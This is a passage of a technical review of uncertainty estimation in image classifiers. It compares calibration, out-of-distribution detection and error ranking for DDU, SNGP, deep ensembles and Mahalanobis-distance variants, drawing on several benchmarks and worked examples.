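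Seligmann and colleagues also tested the Laplace approximation, the technique SNGP uses to estimate its variance, on the last layer of otherwise ordinary networks. *Laplace Redux* (2021) had reported that, in its own WILDS tests, the method was much better calibrated than an ordinary network and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling, especially on shifted data. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, it was well calibrated on the camera-trap images but overconfident on the satellite and cell images, where it was also less accurate than the other methods.

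Some miscalibration under shift has little to do with the uncertainty method. On Camelyon17, the cancer-detection images from different hospitals, Seligmann and colleagues traced most of the loss of accuracy to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using averages recorded during training. When they used averages from the test images instead, the accuracy gap between familiar and new hospitals disappeared and calibration improved. They therefore left this dataset out of their main comparison.

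### What a 2025 study found about recalibration

The most recent broad comparison is by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including mammograms from new scanners, retina photographs from other countries, and drawings of objects that the network had seen only in photographs. Each of their ensembles combined three of these networks picked at random, so the members could have different architectures, unlike in a standard deep ensemble.

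Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members with every recalibration method tested. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower expected calibration error (ECE) on shifted images than scaling the averaged prediction, but higher ECE on familiar images in five of the eight tasks.

The inequality above suggests why. If the members are calibrated on familiar images, their ensemble is underconfident on those images. Under shift, the members become overconfident, and the lower confidence produced by averaging offsets part of that error. Scaling after averaging removes the underconfidence, which improves calibration on familiar images but leaves less protection against overconfidence under shift.

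For single networks, the most consistent remedy was a small change to temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out images, about one for every ten, and labeled each as equally likely to belong to every class. This raises $T$, because confident predictions on textures now increase the loss. The change improved calibration under shift even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures, and worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shift. However, it often worsened calibration on familiar images. With ensembles, adding textures often worsened calibration on both familiar and shifted images.

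Networks built from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. The best results overall came from fine-tuning such models, scaling each one and then averaging them. The study included neither DDU nor SNGP, but a DDU developer could fit $T$ with texture photographs too. That would make DDU's softmax less confident by applying the same factor to every image, familiar or not.

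### Using density to lower confidence

Several researchers have instead used density to set a different temperature for each image. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, start with the same class-wise Gaussians as DDU. They rescale the log density to a number $s$ between 0 and 1 and multiply the logits by it:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log q(z)-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}\right), \qquad p(y\mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(s(x)\cdot\mathrm{logit}(x)\bigr)$$

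Here $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest log densities among the training images, and clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Multiplying by $s$ is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1/s$. For a network with two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the confidence changes as follows:

| Rescaled density $s$ | Temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
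| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.50 |

In evidential deep learning, the network predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set. Yoon and Kim's version gives class $c$ a parameter $\exp(s \cdot \mathrm{logit}_c)$, and averaging over the distribution produces exactly the softmax above. The sum of the parameters is a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. Bui and Liu's Density-Softmax also scales the logits by a normalized density, but Yoon and Kim note that it obtains the density differently.

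One objection to DDU is that it has two scores and no rule for combining them into a single ranking. These methods avoid this problem by producing a single confidence that researchers can test for calibration. Both a low density and a softmax spread evenly across classes lower it.

The formula does not guarantee calibrated confidence, because density does not indicate which predictions are right. Suppose blur and noise both lower the density to $s = 0.55$, and the logits are 4 and 0 as before, so the confidence is 0.90 in both cases. If the network is right on 90% of the blurred images but only 70% of the noisy ones, its confidence is correct for blur and 20 points too high for noise. Rescaling the logits to give a confidence of 0.70 would correct it for noise but make it 20 points too low for blur.

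The choice of endpoints is also a problem because a single odd training image can set $d_{\min}$ and change the confidence of every later prediction. If an image's density is below that of every training image, $s$ is 0 and all classes become equally likely, which means a confidence of 10% on CIFAR-10. This is sensible for a picture of a house number, but it is 40 points too low for badly blurred frogs if the network still classifies half of them correctly. The tie also erases the network's original prediction unless the software saves it.

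Yoon and Kim measured calibration only on clean CIFAR-10 images, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, summed over classes and averaged over images. Like NLL, it depends on both accuracy and calibration. Lower scores are better, and their method scored 14.3, while the next best, PostNet, scored 22.8. But their method also classified 91.1% of images correctly, compared with 84.8% for PostNet. Multiplying the logits by a positive $s$ does not change which class has the highest predicted probability, so the gain in accuracy must come mainly from other changes they made to the training. The Brier scores therefore don't show how much the density contributed.

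The developers tested shift detection on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The method's area under the precision-recall curve was 57.9% at severity 1, compared with 56.4% for an ordinary network's softmax confidence, and 77.7% against 75.0% at severity 5. These gains are small and come from the developers' own tests, which did not measure whether the flattened probabilities match accuracy under shift. The comparison also left out DDU, SNGP and deep ensembles. The network was a VGG-16, which lacks residual connections, and DDU's density had performed poorly on it, so the method might do better on a residual network.

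In a 2025 comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues independently tested a related method, density-aware calibration, which Tomani and colleagues proposed in 2023. It adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far that image's features lie from their nearest neighbors at several layers of the network, and developers use it together with an ordinary recalibration method. It substantially improved calibration on mammograms from new scanners but made little difference on chest X-rays or on two sets of everyday photographs. On the Camelyon17 images, it made calibration under shift worse when combined with two of the recalibration methods. Temperature scaling with texture photographs was more consistent across the eight tasks, although it uses a single temperature for all images.

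## Can density scores detect new classes that resemble the training classes?

A density score ought to do best on new classes, since the network gets every image from them wrong. On CIFAR-10, independent tests mostly support this, and DDU detects CIFAR-100 images about as well as an ensemble of ten networks. On ImageNet, DDU is much worse than a single ordinary network at detecting new classes that resemble the training classes.

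### The *probly* benchmark

The newest figures are from the benchmark that Hofman and colleagues published with their *probly* software in 2026. They ran each method with three random seeds. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from standard pretrained weights for 20 epochs. Each deep ensemble has ten networks.

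DDU uses feature density as its score. The ensemble and SNGP both use mutual information, which SNGP computes from 100 sets of logits drawn from its Gaussian process. The near-OOD test for CIFAR-10 uses CIFAR-100 images. The far-OOD figure is an average over four datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places.

For ImageNet, the near-OOD figure averages results on two datasets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's. NINCO has 5,879 images, and its makers inspected each one to make sure it showed no ImageNet object. The far-OOD figure averages results on textures and on wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. All figures in the table are detection AUROCs.

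| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU density | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ten networks, mutual information | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ten networks, credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

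On CIFAR-10, DDU did best among the single-network methods. It beat the ordinary network by 2.7 points on near-OOD images and 2.3 on far-OOD images, and did as well as the ensemble's mutual information. These results are good independent support for what DDU's developers reported.

On ImageNet's near-OOD images, DDU scored nearly 10 points below the ordinary network. Its results varied more between runs than those of most other entries (a standard deviation of 0.012), but far too little to explain the gap. Of the other 23 entries in the ImageNet table, only two scored lower and one tied. On far-OOD images, DDU scored 2 points above the ordinary network and 2 points below the ensemble.

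Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, did surprisingly well. It leaves the order of the classes unchanged for each image, but it can change which of two images has the higher entropy. A single network with temperature scaling detected ImageNet's near-OOD images slightly better than the ensemble's mutual information did, and it beat DDU on both ImageNet tests.

Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles for good results on every task, and call DDU "a sound alternative" when efficiency matters too. Their table doesn't support choosing DDU for near-OOD detection on ImageNet, where an ordinary network does better than DDU and needs no Gaussians.

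### Near-OOD images are not always harder

For the ordinary network, ImageNet's near-OOD and far-OOD images were about equally hard to detect (0.777 and 0.779). The results for individual datasets suggest why the two averages can come out so close:

| Method | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) | iNaturalist (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten networks, mutual information | 0.717 | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
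| SNGP | 0.683 | 0.822 | 0.752 | 0.781 |

Both methods did better on NINCO than on either of the far-OOD datasets, and much worse on SSB-hard than on any other dataset. An average over SSB-hard and NINCO therefore describes neither well. The breakdown covers only methods that produce several sets of class probabilities per image, which excludes DDU. DDU's average of 0.681 could mean that it did moderately badly on both datasets, or that it did well on NINCO and little better than chance on SSB-hard.

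### The scoring rule changes who wins

The last two rows of the benchmark table use the same ten networks. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten gives to each class. Its uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all sets of class probabilities within those limits. With two classes, one network whose prediction differs from the rest widens the limits as much as five would. Mutual information averages over the networks, so one outlier affects it less than five would.

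This change of score raised the ensemble's near-OOD AUROC by 1.7 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and put the ensemble about 2 points ahead of DDU on each CIFAR-10 test. So DDU matches an ensemble scored by mutual information, but does worse than the same ensemble with the best available score.

A poor uncertainty measure can lower AUROC far more. Hofman and colleagues also tried a measure based on whether the networks disagree about the top class. It is exactly zero whenever they all choose the same class, which they do for most images, familiar or not. With this measure, the ensemble's AUROC against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.901 to 0.799, and SNGP's fell from 0.847 to 0.563. The researchers conclude that a benchmark should state its uncertainty measure as explicitly as its methods.

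SNGP's results call for the same caution. SNGP scored below the ordinary network in all four tests here, but above it in the DDU paper on the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 pair. In the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues measured SNGP's uncertainty with predictive entropy instead of mutual information. The two papers also used different networks and settings, so the choice of uncertainty measure may explain only part of the reversal.

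### DDU's selective prediction result doesn't use the density

The benchmark also includes selective prediction on ordinary ImageNet test images. The areas under the accuracy-rejection curve were 0.935 for the ensemble, 0.928 for DDU, 0.927 for the single network and 0.892 for SNGP. On these figures alone, DDU seems to rank errors about as well as softmax entropy.

The appendix explains the similarity. For this task, the benchmark ranks images by total uncertainty, epistemic and aleatoric combined. The software's version of DDU doesn't provide this total, so Hofman and colleagues used its softmax entropy instead. The 0.928 therefore comes from the softmax entropy of a network trained with spectral normalization, not from the density. So does DDU's 0.995 on CIFAR-10, where the single network got 0.993 and the ensemble 0.997.

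DDU's row in the results table combines results from two different scores, density and softmax entropy. The density detects new classes well on CIFAR-10, and the softmax entropy ranks errors well on familiar images, but the benchmark doesn't show that either score can do both.

### A much lower result in an earlier test

Postels and colleagues (2022) report in their appendix that DDU distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 0.638, while its developers had reported 0.913. The table shows AUROCs, averaged over five runs, for the seven methods Postels and colleagues tested on OOD detection with networks trained on CIFAR-10.

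| Method | STL-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.686 | 0.885 | 0.820 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| DUQ | 0.633 | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| SNGP | 0.726 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| MIR | 0.752 | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DDU | 0.737 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| DCU | 0.725 | 0.992 | 0.921 |

STL-10 is an odd choice for this test because nine of its ten classes are also in CIFAR-10. The only new class is monkeys, which replaces frogs. The column therefore mostly measures whether a score can detect that images of familiar classes come from a different dataset. DDU did better at that than at detecting house numbers, which look nothing like its training images.

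The *probly* result makes it unlikely that 0.638 is typical of DDU. Hofman and colleagues got 0.899 with a ResNet-18, which is also much smaller than the DDU paper's Wide-ResNet-28-10, so a small network can't fully explain the lower score. Postels and colleagues also scored each image by its most likely Gaussian alone, but that probably makes too little difference to explain the gap.

The remaining possible explanations are the training of their DDU network, which was less accurate than the original, and the fitting of its Gaussians. Something in the general set-up also seems to have lowered the scores of other methods. Their ensemble scored 0.758 against CIFAR-100, while the *probly* ensemble scored 0.901, although both had ten networks and used mutual information.

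DCU is the most useful comparison in the table because it computes its score the same way DDU did there, but it scored 0.921 against CIFAR-100, 28 points more than DDU. They differ in how the network learned its features. DCU starts with contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to recognize altered copies of the same image and tell them apart from all other images. To do this, the network has to keep some of the information that separates one frog from another, so it may also keep more information about an unfamiliar animal.

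DCU was also trained for longer and with extensive data augmentation, which Postels and colleagues credit for its higher accuracy, 94.5% on clean images. The comparison shows that class-wise Gaussians can detect similar new classes when the features are good, but the training differences make it unclear how much of the gain comes from the contrastive objective.

They also say that deterministic methods can outperform MC dropout and ensembles at OOD detection. Most of the support for this comes from DCU, the only deterministic method that beat the ensemble on house numbers. No deterministic method beat the ensemble on STL-10. On CIFAR-100, SNGP and MIR both beat the ensemble and MC dropout, which gives the claim some further support.

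The results for networks trained on CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret because the table names seven methods but gives only six sets of values. The missing set is probably DUQ's, since DUQ failed to converge on CIFAR-100. If so, DDU scored 0.764 at detecting CIFAR-10 images, slightly above the ensemble (0.756) and ahead of every other method. That would be strange, given how badly the same version of DDU did when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on detecting CIFAR-100 images, and neither number is safe to rely on.

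### Too few images for each covariance matrix?

DDU's drop on ImageNet may be due to having too few training images to estimate each class's covariance matrix. Each class has about 1,281 images, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ images has rank at most $n-1$, so at least 768 of the 2,048 directions appear to have no variance.

To see why this matters, write the log density of one class using the directions in which its features vary independently. If $a_j$ is the image's distance from the class mean along direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the estimated variance along it, and $d$ is the number of features, then

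$$\log \mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[\frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j} + \log\lambda_j\right] - \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

If any $\lambda_j$ is zero, the density doesn't exist. The usual fix is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every variance, but then $\varepsilon$ determines how much the 768 missing directions count.

Suppose the true variance in each missing direction is 0.001, and the variances in the other 1,280 directions are well estimated and much larger than $\varepsilon$. For a new image of a familiar class, each of those 1,280 directions adds about 1 to the sum of the terms $a_j^2/\lambda_j$. The missing directions add the following:

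| Constant $\varepsilon$ | Added by the 768 missing directions | Share of the whole sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7,680 | 86% |
| 0.001 | 768 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 77 | 6% |

With a small $\varepsilon$, the score mostly measures how far an image departs from the particular training images of a class. New images of familiar classes also depart from those training images, so the score has trouble separating them from images of new classes. With a large $\varepsilon$, the score nearly ignores directions in which an unfamiliar image might stand out. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem because the benchmark had 4,500 training images per class, after setting aside 10% for validation, and its ResNet-18 had only 512 features.

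This remains a hypothesis. The benchmark's description of DDU omits how the software adjusts the covariance matrices and refers readers to the code repository for detailed settings. Several results also show that a shortage of images can't be the only cause.

DDU's far-OOD result is the hardest to reconcile with the covariance hypothesis. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, DDU's far-OOD AUROC fell by 13.7 points, about the same as the ordinary network's 13.3. On near-OOD images, DDU's fell by 21.8 points and the ordinary network's by only 9.5. If the covariance matrices were simply broken, DDU should have lost clearly more than the ordinary network on both tests. The hypothesis can be right only if the missing directions add noise that hides small departures from the training data but not large ones, which is plausible but untested.

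Mukhoti and colleagues also had fewer images per class than features on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their density still beat softmax entropy on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it beat a small ensemble at detecting ImageNet-O. The ImageNet-O test was unusually hard for softmax scores because the dataset was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies with high confidence. But the two results show that a density can be useful even when its covariance matrices need adjusting.

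PostNet's result suggests that density methods can fail on ImageNet for other reasons. PostNet uses a more flexible density model without covariance matrices, and Hofman and colleagues gave it only 16 features there. It had the worst near-OOD result in the table, 0.547.

The lack of spectral normalization is another possible explanation, as it was for DDU's weak ImageNet result in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark. Here too, the ResNet-50 started from weights trained without it. In the DDU preprint's CIFAR-100 experiment, leaving it out made the density score worse at detecting Tiny-ImageNet images but not house numbers. The ImageNet results show a similar pattern, since the score did worst on images that resemble the training classes.

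Researchers could test the two explanations with little computation by keeping the fine-tuned ResNet-50 and replacing the 1,000 covariance matrices with one shared by all classes, estimated from 1.28 million images. If near-OOD detection recovered, the shortage of images would be the likely cause; otherwise, the features would be a more likely cause. The *probly* package includes the Mahalanobis distance, which uses a shared covariance matrix, but the ImageNet results table omits it.

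### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Even an accurately estimated covariance matrix leaves another problem. A new breed of dog may differ from the known breeds in only a few directions, while the score adds up distances over hundreds or thousands. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They start from the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to each class, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them:

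$$\mathrm{MD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

They then fit a single background Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features regardless of class. The relative distance subtracts the distance to this background:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \min_c \mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z), \qquad \mathrm{MD}_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

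A high value means that the image is far from every class compared with its distance from the training data as a whole. Apart from constants, the value is a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the background.

Some algebra shows what the subtraction removes. The total covariance is the covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B$. Choose coordinates in which $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and $B$ is diagonal with entries $b_j$. The relative distance to class $c$ is then

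$$\mathrm{MD}_c(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z) = \sum_j\left[(z_j-\mu_{c,j})^2 - \frac{(z_j-\mu_{0,j})^2}{1+b_j}\right]$$

In any direction where all the class means are equal, $b_j$ is zero and $\mu_{c,j}$ equals $\mu_{0,j}$, so the two terms cancel. The means of $K$ classes can differ in at most $K-1$ directions. The relative distance therefore depends on at most 9 of a ResNet-18's 512 directions on CIFAR-10, and at most 999 of a ResNet-50's 2,048 on ImageNet.

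Removing directions in which the known classes don't differ can make a similar new class much easier to detect. Suppose each of 512 directions has variance 1 within every class, and a new class lies 4 units from the nearest known class, entirely within the 9 directions where the known classes differ. Over all 512 directions, the squared distance averages 512 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of 32, and 528 for the new class. The two groups overlap heavily, and the AUROC is about 0.64. If the score uses only those 9 directions, the averages are 9 and 25 with much less spread, and the AUROC is about 0.95. This simplified calculation ignores the small background term that remains in the 9 directions.

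Ren and colleagues found that the relative distance beat the ordinary one on several hard near-OOD tests, including distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10, detecting chatbot requests outside the known topics, and detecting DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. The largest gain, about 15 points of AUROC, was on the DNA sequences.

Because of the same algebra, the correction also prevents the relative distance from detecting images that are unusual only in directions where the known classes don't differ. This drawback matters more for far-OOD images than for near-OOD ones.

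Switching from DDU to the relative distance also makes two changes at once, pooling the covariance matrices and subtracting the background. To show which change helped, a fair test on the *probly* ImageNet network would include the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which only pools the matrices.

### Normalizing the length of the features

Mueller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace a different weakness to the length of the feature vectors. Mahalanobis-based detection works well with some ImageNet networks and badly with others. They connect the difference to how much feature length varies, since large variation contradicts the assumption that all classes have Gaussian features with the same covariance. Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

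$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert_2}, \qquad s(x) = \min_c\,(\tilde z-\tilde\mu_c)^\top\tilde\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde z-\tilde\mu_c)$$

The means $\tilde\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ come from the normalized training features.

A network with two features might have a frog class centered at (10, 0) with, for simplicity, an identity covariance matrix. A clear picture of a frog has features (14, 0), and a picture of a toad, a class absent from training, has features (9, 3). The frog's squared distance from the center is 16 and the toad's is 10, so the toad counts as more familiar under the ordinary score. After normalization to unit length, the frog and the center are both at (1, 0), while the toad is at about (0.95, 0.32), a squared distance of about 0.10 from the center. The frog then counts as more familiar.

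Mueller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet networks with different architectures and kinds of pretraining, and found that normalization consistently improved Mahalanobis-based detection. Their test covers a wider range of models than the *probly* figures for ImageNet, which come from one architecture with one set of pretrained weights. But their method uses a shared covariance matrix, so the result doesn't show how normalization would affect DDU, which uses separate ones.

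Normalization also discards any information in the feature vector's length. If an unfamiliar image produced a short feature vector pointing in the same direction as a frog's, the ordinary distance could detect it but the normalized distance could not. Neither correction can undo feature collapse.

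## Why do the gains shrink when the shift is gradual?

A score that only measures unfamiliarity is enough to find errors on new classes, but not on gradually corrupted images, because the network still classifies many of those correctly. Feature density is poorly suited to ranking errors on corrupted images because it ignores the boundary between classes. Postels and colleagues also attribute the problem to the network's fixed weights and the way spectral normalization measures distance, though the evidence for these causes is weaker.

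### Density ignores the boundary between classes

Take a network with two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two equally common classes. Each class has Gaussian features with variance 1 in every direction, one centered at (−2, 0) and the other at (2, 0). The best classifier looks only at the sign of $z_1$, and the probability it gives to the right-hand class is $1/(1+e^{-4z_1})$. Now move an image away from the center of the right-hand class in two different ways:

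| Features | Log density relative to (2, 0) | Chance that the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.03% |
| (2, 5) | −12.5 | 0.03% |
| (0, 0) | −1.3 | 50% |

Moving five units sideways lowers the log density by $5^2/2 = 12.5$ and leaves the prediction as safe as before. Moving two units towards the other class lowers it by $2^2/2 = 2$, but both classes now contribute equally to the density, which adds back $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. The log density falls by only about 1.3 in total, even though the two classes are now equally likely. About a quarter of ordinary images from these two classes have a lower density than the image at (0, 0), so a threshold strict enough to reject it would reject them too.

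The example assumes that $z_1$ still determines the class at (2, 5), where there are no training images. This is reasonable if blur has moved a picture of a frog there. If the image shows a toad, a class the network was not trained on, the prediction is wrong and the low density is a useful warning. The density is the same in both cases, so it can be good at detecting new classes and bad at ranking errors.

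Extra features make the problem worse. On unshifted images from the two classes, density ranks errors with an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.96 for softmax entropy. Adding 98 features that have the same Gaussian distribution in both classes lowers density's AUROC to about 0.53, because density adds up departures in all 100 directions and only one of them affects the prediction. Entropy stays at 0.96 because the classifier ignores the new features. Real classes differ in more than one direction, so this example exaggerates the effect.

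Postels and colleagues make the same point. They accept that an image's position in feature space carries some information about whether the prediction is right, but consider features a poor basis for judging correctness because they also contain other information.

### The best score is a ratio

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive what a score should measure if its only job is to find errors. Let $p_c$ be the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two hypotheses, the best confidence score is

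$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

Among all rules that reject the same share of right predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. If a share $a$ of all predictions is right, the ordinary density of the inputs is

$$p(x) = a\,p_c(x) + (1-a)\,p_w(x)$$

Density is therefore a weighted sum of $p_c$ and $p_w$, the two quantities whose ratio matters. In the example, moving from (2, 0) to (2, 5) multiplies both by $e^{-12.5}$, which makes the density much smaller but doesn't change the ratio.

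Heng and Soh also prove that softmax confidence is an optimal score if it equals the true chance that the prediction is right. The calibration tests showed that this condition usually fails on corrupted images. Far from the training data, confidence may not even rank predictions correctly, so density could add useful information there.

### Do fixed weights explain it?

In their appendix, Postels and colleagues argue that deterministic methods leave out uncertainty about the network's weights. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $X$ and $Y$ the training images and labels, and $q(\theta)$ an approximate distribution over the weights that fit those data. The full distribution of the features $z$ is then

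$$p(z \mid X,Y) = \int_\theta \left(\int_x p(z \mid x,\theta)\,p(x \mid X,Y)\,dx\right) q(\theta)\,d\theta$$

A deterministic method puts all the probability on one setting, $\hat\theta$, which leaves only the inner integral:

$$p(z \mid X,Y) = \int_x p(z \mid x,\hat\theta)\,p(x \mid X,Y)\,dx$$

The inner integral covers variation among inputs, which they say explains the good results on OOD detection. Without the outer integral, the method may underestimate its uncertainty and indicate the network's errors poorly.

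Their CIFAR results partly fit this argument. MC dropout and ensembles, which use many settings of the weights, ranked errors best. SNGP, which treats the weights of its output layer as uncertain, came next. But fixed weights can't be the whole cause, because softmax entropy, like DDU, comes from one fixed setting, and it beat DDU by 11 points of AUROC on CIFAR-10-C.

Restoring the outer integral would not make the density account for the class boundary either. Suppose uncertainty about the weights doubled the variance of both Gaussians in the two-class example. The log density would then fall by 6.25 on moving to (2, 5) and by about 0.3 on moving to (0, 0), so it would still rank the two points in the wrong order.

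The distribution over weights that a method uses also matters. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, point out that Bayesian methods usually fix their prior, the distribution they assume before learning from the labels. Their prior instead depends on both the training inputs and the new ones, so uncertainty rises far from the training data. They train the method on small random samples of the training set, which imitate a range of possible shifts, and report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. If they are right, averaging over weights under a conventional prior is not enough.

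Sorting the main methods in Postels and colleagues' tests by these two explanations shows a gap:

| | One setting of the weights | Many settings, or a distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Score ignores the class predictions** | DDU, MIR, DCU | none |
| **Score uses the class predictions** | softmax entropy | SNGP (output layer only), MC dropout, ensemble |

With that cell empty, the tests can't show how uncertain weights would affect a density. The results in the left-hand column also fit poorly with the boundary explanation. MIR and DCU ignore the boundary, as DDU does, but they came within about a point of softmax entropy on CIFAR-10-C. Neither the boundary nor fixed weights can explain why DDU did so much worse than MIR. That difference must come from the features or from the researchers' questionable setup of DDU.

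### Distances between images

Spectral normalization relies on straight-line distances between images, which Postels and colleagues suspect mean little for high-dimensional data like photographs. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels and three color channels, or 3,072 numbers. Raising all of them by 0.1 moves the image by $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. Raising only the 192 numbers in an 8 × 8 patch by 0.4 moves it the same distance, since $0.4\sqrt{192} = 0.1\sqrt{3072}$. The first change makes the picture a little brighter, while the second could hide a frog's head. A network that preserved distances perfectly would treat the two changes as equally large.

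Their evidence is the experiment with rotated digits described earlier, which related the strength of the regularization to rAULC. The full results also cover DUQ and SNGP:

| Method | What the regularization does | Pearson correlation with rAULC | Spearman correlation with rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | gradient penalty, preserves distances | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | spectral normalization, preserves distances | −0.30 | −0.43 |
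| SNGP | spectral normalization, preserves distances | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | reconstruction, preserves information | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the results follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only their order. For DUQ and MIR, the parameter is the weight of an extra term in the training loss, so a larger value means stronger regularization. For DDU and SNGP, it caps how far a layer can stretch distances, so a smaller value does.

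This makes the signs for DDU and SNGP ambiguous. Postels and colleagues label the table as correlations with regularization strength but don't state whether they reversed the sign of the cap. If they did, tighter spectral normalization went with better error ranking for SNGP and slightly worse ranking for DDU. If they didn't, the directions swap. Either way, the correlations for the two methods have opposite signs.

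The correlations may also rest on few points. Postels and colleagues list 11 caps, from 1 to 15, in their search for the best setting. If each correlation uses one average per cap, its absolute value must exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. DDU's Pearson correlation of −0.30 is well short of that, and SNGP's 0.58 is slightly short.

The network was also poorly suited to testing DDU and SNGP because it apparently had no residual connections. The experiment therefore varied only the upper bound of the distance condition, while feature collapse depends on the lower bound.

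DUQ's result is better evidence, because a gradient penalty doesn't need residual connections. The more strongly the penalty tied features to straight-line distances, the worse DUQ ranked errors. Validation loss was lowest when the penalty's weight was zero. MIR, which makes no assumption about distance, improved with stronger regularization. These results support the suspicion about distances, though only on small images of digits.

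A poor measure of distance still wouldn't explain why density does better on new classes than on gradual shift, because misleading distances between images should worsen results on both tasks. Postels and colleagues found that the strength of distance-preserving regularization had no clear relation to OOD detection either. A poor distance measure is more relevant to why DDU ranks errors worse than MIR does.

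### Density as a gate

Mukhoti and colleagues have a good answer to much of this. They designed the density score for deciding whether to trust the softmax, and never proposed using it to rank errors. The image at (2, 5) is unlike the training images, so it should have high epistemic uncertainty even if the prediction is right. The image at (0, 0) is ambiguous between known classes and has the maximum softmax entropy. DDU's rule rejects the first image for its low density and flags the second for its high entropy, so it doesn't rely on density to detect ambiguity.

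The rule works well when the shift is abrupt. In the developers' test with digits and pictures of clothing, the densities of the two groups did not overlap. Suppose a new class in the two-feature example is centered at (2, 10). Familiar images rarely fall more than 7 below the peak log density, and images of the new class rarely fall less than 24 below it. Any threshold between these values separates the two groups almost perfectly.

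Under gradual shift, the density has no such gap. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 99% quantile of the training images' densities, presumably so that 99% of those images pass. The table applies such a threshold to the two-feature example. In some rows a corruption moves all the images along the second feature, and in others it moves both classes towards the boundary.

| Movement of the features | Accuracy | Share rejected for low density |
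|---|---|---|
| none | 98% | 1% |
| 1 unit along the second feature | 98% | 4% |
| 2 units along the second feature | 98% | 20% |
| 3 units along the second feature | 98% | 55% |
| 5 units along the second feature | 98% | 98% |
| 1 unit towards the boundary | 84% | under 1% |
| 2 units towards the boundary | 50% | under 1% |

As the images move along the second feature, the gate rejects more and more predictions, even though nearly all of them are correct. It rejects almost none when the images move towards the boundary, even once half the predictions are wrong. A different threshold would change the share rejected in each case without fixing either problem.

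Softmax entropy does better after a move of one unit towards the boundary, where it still ranks the riskiest predictions first. After two units, this ranking fails too. Both classes then have the same features, so every prediction is no better than chance, but the network remains confident about images whose features lie far from the boundary. The shift has changed the relation between features and labels, though not the images' correct labels, and neither of DDU's scores can detect that change.

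### Where should the threshold go?

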